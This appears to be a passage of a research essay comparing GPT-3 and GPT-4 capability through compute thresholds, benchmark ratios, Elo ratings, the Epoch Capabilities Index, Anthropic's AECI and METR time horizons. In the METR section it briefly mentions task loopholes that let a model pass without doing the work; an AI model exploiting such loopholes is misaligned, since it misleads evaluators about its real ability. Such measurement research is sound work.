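Some laws use training compute as a rough sign of capability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models above $10^{26}$. GPT-3, at $3 \times 10^{23}$, is far below both thresholds. If the rumours about its training are right, GPT-4 is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Both thresholds count actual compute, not effective compute, so as methods improve, more capable models can stay below them. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, a developer could have matched a model trained with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP using less than $10^{25}$ within a year. The European Commission can adjust its threshold and designate models on other grounds. A limit based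 on loss, which Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt voluntarily alongside other measures, would account for more efficient pretraining. But as Lorica notes, it would also give laboratories a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, and loss can't measure the capability that adds.

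## Can a single capability score express the gap?

Neither effective compute nor loss measures ability, which is what people usually mean when they ask how many times more powerful GPT-4 was. Even two scores on the same test don't give a single ratio. GPT-3 scored 34.3% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 83.7%, which makes GPT-4 anywhere from 2.4 to 25 times as good, depending on how the scores are compared.

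| Quantity compared | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 better by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34.3% | 83.7% | 2.4 |
| Wrong answers | 65.7% | 16.3% | 4.0 |
| Correct answers, allowing for guessing | 12.4% | 78.3% | 6.3 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.52 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| Odds, allowing for guessing | 0.14 | 3.6 | 25 |

All five calculations are correct. Someone who has to find and fix the mistakes would care most about the number of wrong answers, because GPT-4 gives a quarter as many as GPT-3. To estimate how much of the material each model had learned, a reader would instead adjust the scores for guessing.

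Whether we count correct or wrong answers also changes which test shows more progress. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 gave 1.5 times as many correct answers as GPT-3, a smaller improvement than on MMLU, but it reduced wrong answers by a factor of 5.0, a larger improvement than on MMLU.

On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored 0.0% and GPT-4 scored 66.3%, so calculating how many times better GPT-4 did, whether by correct answers or by odds, requires dividing by zero. The result is infinite only because none of the 164 problems was easy enough for GPT-3 to solve at the first attempt. Epoch AI avoided this problem by using percentage-point differences when it compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the next one. But it concedes that a rise from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than one from 50% to 55%.

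### What a multiple needs

The standard classification of measurement scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 sorted them by the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences are equally large, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as one from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, which have a different ratio. Multiples make sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity, as with length or temperature in kelvins.

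A test score is on a ratio scale if the score itself is what matters, since 80% is twice as many correct answers as 40%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this isn't true of the ability the test is meant to measure. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, and a score of zero on HumanEval does not mean zero programming ability.

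GPT-4 was clearly more capable than GPT-3, but the size of the difference is much harder to establish because a one-point gain in score may represent different gains in ability at different points on the scale. An autopilot may gain most of its value between 99% and 99.99% reliability, while a system for scientific discovery might already be very valuable if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

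### Does the choice of measure make progress look sudden?

From 2022, many researchers described "emergent abilities", where small models score near zero on a task and larger ones suddenly do well. Multi-digit arithmetic in the GPT-3 models was a well-known example. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that the sudden improvement often came from how the tasks were scored.

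Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$, and the answer has $n$ digits. If the digits are independent, then

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^n, \qquad \text{expected wrong digits} = n(1-p)$$

For a five-digit answer, raising the chance of getting each digit right from 50% to 70% and then to 90% raises the share of perfect answers from 3% to 17% and then to 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly over the same steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for the BIG-bench tasks appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

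One reply is that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so the sudden improvement is real for the user. Another is that some jumps remain when the measure changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did no better than guessing on MMLU and several other tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave credit for the probability placed on the right answer.

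Lack of practice with the type of question in the test may explain some of those remaining jumps, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that they gradually disappear when models train on it. GPT-4's rise from GPT-3's score of zero on HumanEval is a large gain in usefulness, but it isn't evidence that a new ability appeared at some point between the two models. OpenAI forecast part of the rise from much smaller models.

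### Ratings from human votes

Chess players have a scale that avoids some of these problems. Each player has an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, a player with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and a player with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning.

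The same formula works for language models if people act as the judges. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in the spring of 2023, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so the site can rank two models even if no visitor has compared them directly. In May 2023 the site rated GPT-4 at 1274 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1155. Under the formula, that 119-point lead means people would prefer GPT-4's answer 66% of the time. This is close to the 70.2% in OpenAI's test, which corresponds to a lead of 149 points.

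GPT-3 never had a rating, because the site tested models tuned for conversation and davinci was a base model. Older votes by OpenAI's contractors can only partly make up for this. Converted to Elo points, they put the largest InstructGPT 301 points ahead of GPT-3, or 156 points ahead if GPT-3 got a good prompt. That 145-point change from prompting is about as large as the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's test. Linking GPT-3 to GPT-4 would also require votes comparing InstructGPT with a later model.

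Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero, but converting them to another scale gives a true zero. Lewis, who credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the point, explains that the ratings come from an older model in which each player has a strength proportional to $10^{R/400}$, where $R$ is the player's Elo rating. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. By this measure, GPT-4 was about twice as strong as GPT-3.5 on Chatbot Arena and 2.4 times as strong in OpenAI's test.

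These multiples are valid, but only for the odds of winning a vote. A model that beats another in 999 programming contests out of 1,000 has odds of 999 to 1, but hardly anyone would call it a thousand times better at programming. It might make only slightly fewer mistakes in a contest where any mistake loses.

Voters also reward things other than ability. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena added the length and formatting of answers to its statistical model to estimate the effect of style separately. Longer answers won more votes, and length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. After this adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Votes also may not reflect abilities that a question doesn't require, such as skill at calculus when a visitor asks for a recipe.

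### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks have right answers, so they depend less on taste, but models from different years have rarely been tested on the same ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to put all these models on one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which also produced the estimate of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. The method is based on item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams.

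The index treats every model as having a capability $C$, and every benchmark as having a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35 more.

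Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so the program finds the values of all three that together best fit the scores. An invented example shows how this links models that share no test. Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0.

1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0.
2. A middle model scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2.
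3. The middle model also takes a hard test and scores 27%. That score puts it 1 unit below the test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3.
4. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the test's difficulty, at 4.

The new model is 4 units above the old one, although the two never answered the same question. This result depends entirely on the middle model. If the middle model had practised for the easy test, the hard test would look harder than it is, making the new model look stronger than it is.

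Real data contain many such links but also many gaps. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current version. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's best score across settings such as thinking effort. It also rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions.

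The benchmark scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The original paper assigns a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fixes the capabilities of two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

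Ratios between scores are meaningless because the scale's zero point is an arbitrary choice. GPT-5's score is 1.7 times GPT-4's on the paper's scale (2.65 versus 1.60), but only 1.2 times on the current index (150 versus 122). Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

The same difference in points multiplies the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)* gives that model 106 points, 16 fewer than GPT-4. By the formula, a 16-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 3.6 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and by 29 on one with ARC-AGI's.

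### GPT-4's score and GPT-3's missing one

Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* gives GPT-4 a score of 122 in December 2026, ranking it 187th of 248 models. The highest score is 173. GPT-4 ranked first of five models at its release and stayed first for about a year. No model since has led for a third as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In November 2025, Epoch AI had given GPT-4 a score of 126. The model hadn't changed, but Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so adding new benchmarks and models can change old scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score changed more than GPT-4's. In an earlier set of results from 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-3.5 Turbo at 113 and GPT-4 at 126, so the gap has since grown from 13 points to 16. The 90% ranges in those earlier results were already wide, at 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 105 to 118 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

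Epoch AI lists GPT-3's index score as "N/A". The index leaves out every model released before 2023 because there is too little data on them. It also requires at least four scores that fall between 10% and 90% after the correction for guessing, since a score near either end says little about how weak or strong a model is. Epoch AI's page for GPT-3 has only four results in total:

| Result for GPT-3 | Does it help to place the model? |
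|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 72% | No, the index does not use BoolQ |
| HellaSwag, 78% | Yes, it is about 71% after the correction for guessing |
| GSM8K, 9% | Not much, it is below the 10% limit |
| METR time horizon, 9 seconds | Not much, it is close to the bottom of the scale |

Better published data for GPT-3 include scores of 86.4% on LAMBADA, 71.2% on TriviaQA and 43.9% on MMLU, all benchmarks that the index uses. With HellaSwag, GPT-3 has four scores in the required range. But different groups obtained these scores with different prompts, and GPT-Fathom's scoring method would reduce the HellaSwag score to zero.

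Comparing GPT-3 with a weak model that has a score still gives a rough estimate. Falcon-40B, an open model from May 2023, currently has 91 points. It beat GPT-3 by 83% to 72% on BoolQ, by 34% to 9% on GSM8K and by 57% to 43.9% on MMLU, while the two were about level on BBH. GPT-3 would therefore probably score below 91, more than 31 points behind GPT-4. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 28 points, so the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 looks at least as large.

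The earlier results from 2026 weaken this conclusion. Falcon-40B then had 104 points, 22 fewer than GPT-4, and GPT-5 had 24 more than GPT-4, so GPT-3 could have been slightly closer to GPT-4 than GPT-5 was. Since a new fit can move the estimate by nine points without anyone testing GPT-3 again, we can't yet tell from the index which step was larger.

Even if the 31-point gap were reliable, it wouldn't mean much to most people. Ho and colleagues suggest using the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, since many people have used both models. In that unit, o1-mini is about half a step above GPT-4. They also relate the index to the length of the tasks a model can finish. Epoch AI reports that when the index first came out, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of that length.

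### Is there one ability to measure?

The formula gives each model a single capability score, so it assumes that a model that is better at one task is better at every task, apart from noise. This is partly true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well on one type of test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general factor of intelligence, which he called $g$.

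Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as between those of the same kind (0.79).

The correlation between benchmarks is weaker evidence for a single underlying capability than it seems, because newer models are better at almost everything. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but they aren't the same trait. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark covering models from 2019 to 2025 will rank them in the same order as nearly any other benchmark. The fairer test is whether scores also correlate among models of the same age and cost, but there is much less data on that.

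The index also predicts individual scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that its predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, the program had already used these scores to fit the values, so predicting new ones would be a harder test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single capability score leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variation, similar to the 40 to 60% usually found in human intelligence tests.

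The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at working through tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. GPT-5 scored lowest. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) supports the idea that this difference is real. It calculated separate indexes for the two subjects. Claude models scored above their general level in software engineering across most generations, although the shortfall in mathematics had nearly disappeared in two recent ones.

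The large first component has two possible explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything when it rises, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. "Claudiness" slightly favours the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

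The number of abilities researchers find also depends on which models and tests they include. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single factor. The index also depends on how questions are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give its questions about twice as much weight.

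A single ability score ranks GPT-3 and GPT-4 correctly but hides much about the size of the gap between them. GPT-4's lead varied widely from test to test. Some of that variation comes from the tests' difficulty and slope, which the index accounts for. The index cannot account for a model that knows many facts but reasons badly, and GPT-3's strong trivia scores suggest it was such a model.

### Is a point always worth the same?

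Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the ECI is an interval scale, and it makes sense to compare the sizes of two gains. Lewis disagrees and argues that AI capability has "no good y-axis".

His first objection is that the size of the intervals comes from the S-shaped curve Epoch AI chose, not from the data. Other curves fit benchmark results about as well. On the logistic curve in the formula, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is slightly larger than one from 10% to 50%. On the curve of the normal distribution, another common choice, the first rise is only 60% as large as the second.

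Lewis concedes that the choice of curve mostly affects fine detail. A model's index score correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank, so a different curve would leave the overall picture much the same. But the choice matters more for very weak models. The two curves differ most near 0% and 100%, and GPT-3 scored near zero on many of the tests that GPT-4 passed, so the gap between them would depend on the curve more than most gaps between models.

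A second objection is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the measure changes along with the models. Epoch AI reports that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Around the same time, many new benchmarks appeared that tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from testing reasoning models on benchmarks that suit them.

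Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in three other measures and found it in two. Lewis replies that those two have the same weakness, because each combines older tests with newer, sharper ones. He admits his evidence is far from conclusive.

A stricter method would require every benchmark to have the same slope, so that each additional point always multiplied the odds of a correct answer by the same amount, as with Elo ratings. Researchers would have to discard most existing benchmarks, and the score would still measure skill at answering benchmark questions. A looser method, which drops the assumption about the curve, could use all the data but would only rank the models.

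Lewis argues persuasively that a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests. Comparisons of size could still be meaningful, for example if several reasonable curves and sets of benchmarks all showed a larger step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than the next one. Nobody has published such a check, and it would first require a score for GPT-3.

### Anthropic's version of the index

These doubts matter outside research because Anthropic uses such an index when assessing the risks of its own models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

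Anthropic wanted to detect whether AI was speeding up its own research. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to the scores of later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, so it is legitimate to calculate on an interval scale. Lewis's objections still apply, because they concern the intervals.

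The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three dates separated the two lines. Progress had sped up by this measure, but it was unclear by how much. Each line was based on only a few models. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

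The index also couldn't show the cause. Anthropic interviewed the researchers responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human work done without much help from AI. It acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details were confidential. Technical staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because research also needs computing power. In September 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

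## What does the length of the tasks each model can finish show?

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model finishes in half of its attempts. Time has a true zero, unlike a capability index, so time horizons can be compared as multiples. METR's original figures were about 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, a factor of 36. This is the closest thing to a literal answer to how many times more capable GPT-4 was. But the factor falls to about 23 on METR's revised tasks, and the "GPT-3" that METR tested was not the model OpenAI released in 2020.

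### How METR times people and tests models

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes about 8 hours.

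The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had to estimate it. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

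Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also be far from even on individual tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

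How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A model's horizon is therefore closer to the time a new employee would need for the same tasks than to the time an experienced one would.

Leaving out people's failed attempts also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that changed every task's estimated length by the same factor would change both models' horizons but not the ratio between them, so the ratio is more reliable than either horizon.

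### Thirty-six or twenty-three?

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a revised set of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. It also wanted more long tasks to test newer models.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | not tested |
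| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-4's horizon divided by GPT-3's | 36 | 23, using the old figure for GPT-3 |
| GPT-5's horizon divided by GPT-4's | 25 | 61 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Even if GPT-3's 9 seconds were exact, GPT-4's task length could be anywhere from 17 to 69 times as long under the original interval.

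Using the original figures, Epoch AI found that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With the revised tasks, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is much larger, although the models were the same. On the original tasks, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than 50% longer than the March version's, and the revision erased most of that difference.

METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. GPT-3 would also have needed substantial changes to its agent scaffold. The figure of 23 therefore combines an old measurement of GPT-3 with a new one of GPT-4. Re-testing GPT-3 might not have changed its horizon much, because the new tasks were all longer than the ones it could do, but nobody has checked.

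At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The switch can't explain GPT-4's lower score, because METR tested the March version on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew that version. But the software can affect scores. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them.

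### GPT-3's nine seconds

The two horizons come from almost entirely different tasks. Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks, and the table shows the average success rates on each.

| Task set | Number of tasks | Human time | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA, single steps in software work | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | 65% | 95% | 98% |
| HCAST, varied software tasks | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0% | 1% | 23% |
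| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 7 | 8 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3's horizon depends on which of the very short tasks it got right. GPT-4 passed nearly all of those, so its horizon depends mostly on HCAST. Few tasks take between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge limits how well they can measure horizons in that range. GPT-3.5's horizon falls in that range, since it passed nearly all of the shorter tasks and almost none of the longer ones.

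Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the overall trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks tends to shift all the models' horizons together. This reasoning applies less well to the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because if the HCAST tasks happened to be easy for their length, GPT-4's horizon would rise and GPT-3's would hardly change.

The clocks also started at different points. For the SWAA tasks, METR employees read the general instructions before the timer started. On HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. GPT-4's 5.4 minutes therefore includes some reading time that GPT-3's 9 seconds does not, which makes the gap look wider.

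Guessing probably has the opposite effect, making GPT-3's estimated horizon too long and the gap too narrow. Some SWAA questions offer four choices, and the formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses.

GPT-3's zero on HCAST is also a poor measure of how close it came to finishing the tasks. The tasks required commands in a fixed format. In one published example, the model received a reminder of the format and still got it wrong, so the software couldn't carry out its commands. The same kind of problem lowered GPT-3's scores on multiple-choice tests, and fine-tuning might have fixed some of it.

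Finally, the model tested as GPT-3 was davinci-002, OpenAI's replacement for the original davinci. Kwa and colleagues used it because the original was no longer available and OpenAI advertised the two as equivalent. They plotted its result at GPT-3's 2020 release date. The true gap was wider than 36-fold if the replacement was better than the original, and narrower if it was worse.

### The choice of curve

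A METR note from March 2026 examined how much the results depend on the statistics and explained a mistake METR had just corrected. The fitting program had penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, which made all the curves slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses the 50% line further from the middle of the range of task lengths, so strong models' horizons came out too long and weak models' too short. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. For GPT-3, it should if anything raise the horizon and narrow the gap with GPT-4.

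Better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve flatter. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR tried about a dozen reasonable curves, and most of the resulting horizons stayed within the existing error margins. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, which could often shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The revision of GPT-4's figure is an example.

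### Is a task 36 times as long 36 times as hard?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises a possibility that would give the multiple a simple meaning. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every second of human work. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by one horizon:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

On this assumption, GPT-4 made fatal mistakes at 1/36 of GPT-3's rate. GPT-3's chance of finishing a 5.4-minute task would be one in $2^{36}$, or about one in 69 billion.

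METR's curve gives a very different answer. A model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is typically 4 to 6 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the ratio is 5 for both models, $\beta$ is about 0.86, and GPT-3 would finish a 5.4-minute task about 4% of the time. GPT-4's odds of success would be about 22 times GPT-3's on a task of any length. We can't tell from GPT-3's results which curve is right, because it failed every longer task. But the half-life formula doesn't quite fit the models METR measured, because it predicts an 80% horizon only about 3 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

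METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a team could divide them up. It intends its long tasks to have parts that depend on each other, like debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault. GPT-4 was bad at such tasks. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by its November version and found that in 12 of them it had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The same was true of only 2 out of 32 failures by o1, a later reasoning model.

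Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether difficulty rises steadily with length. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. The two statisticians let the data determine the relationship instead:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the model's ability, and $f$ is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for a model. The curve turned out almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and fairly straight elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

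GPT-4's horizon is at the start of the flat stretch, where a small improvement can lengthen a model's horizon a lot. That may be one reason its figure changed so easily. If we leave out the flat stretch, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 runs from 9 seconds to 2 minutes, a factor of 13. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 then starts where the flat stretch ends, at 30 minutes, and runs to between 138 and 214 minutes, a factor of 5 to 7. By this rough calculation, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger, even on the revised tasks.

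Nguyen and Fithian's other finding casts more doubt on a literal multiple. They rescaled their estimates of each model's ability, which aren't lengths of time, and the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, better than their own estimates of the horizons did. METR's figures may therefore work better as ability scores written in minutes than as the lengths of tasks that models can really do half the time.

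Lewis makes a similar objection. A model's measured horizon grows roughly exponentially with its total score on METR's tasks, so equal gains in score multiply the horizon by equal amounts. Treating minutes as a direct measure of capability also gives absurd results, because Claude Opus 4.6 gained more minutes over Opus 4.5 than all earlier models put together had gained from nothing. Similarly, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 added about 5 minutes, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added more than 2 hours. Ratios of minutes seem more sensible than differences, but the fact that time has a true zero doesn't prove that those ratios measure capability.

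### Reliability and other kinds of work

Someone who needs dependable results will care more about the 80% horizon. If it is five times shorter than the 50% horizon for both models, it would be about 2 seconds for GPT-3 and a little over a minute for GPT-4. The ratio between the models would still be 36, but the estimate for GPT-4 would fall in the gap between the two main sets of tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

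The multiple could also differ for other work. Even within software, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon about one-seventh as long on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, as on METR's original tasks. Kwa and colleagues think this is partly because the people labelling the problems underestimated how long the easier ones would take.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer, with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely in length. If horizons do grow at similar rates, the ratio between GPT-3 and GPT-4 might be similar in other areas. But some tasks that people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for models. A time horizon also means little in video understanding, where, as Nguyen and Fithian note, METR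 found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and whether a model succeeds at it.

METR stresses that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can automate every job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to check. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

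### The latest models

The longest time horizon Epoch AI lists, 17 hours and 25 minutes, is about 200 times GPT-4's original figure and 300 times its revised one. But since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the revised tasks. Only 31 of those tasks take 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the report's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Forty hours is about 440 times GPT-4's original horizon. Faisal puts the current doubling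 time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, a 36-fold increase takes about 19 months, compared with the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Outside researchers can't run the new tasks on GPT-3 or the first GPT-4, because neither model is still available through the public API.

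## What would a sound measurement across task types require?

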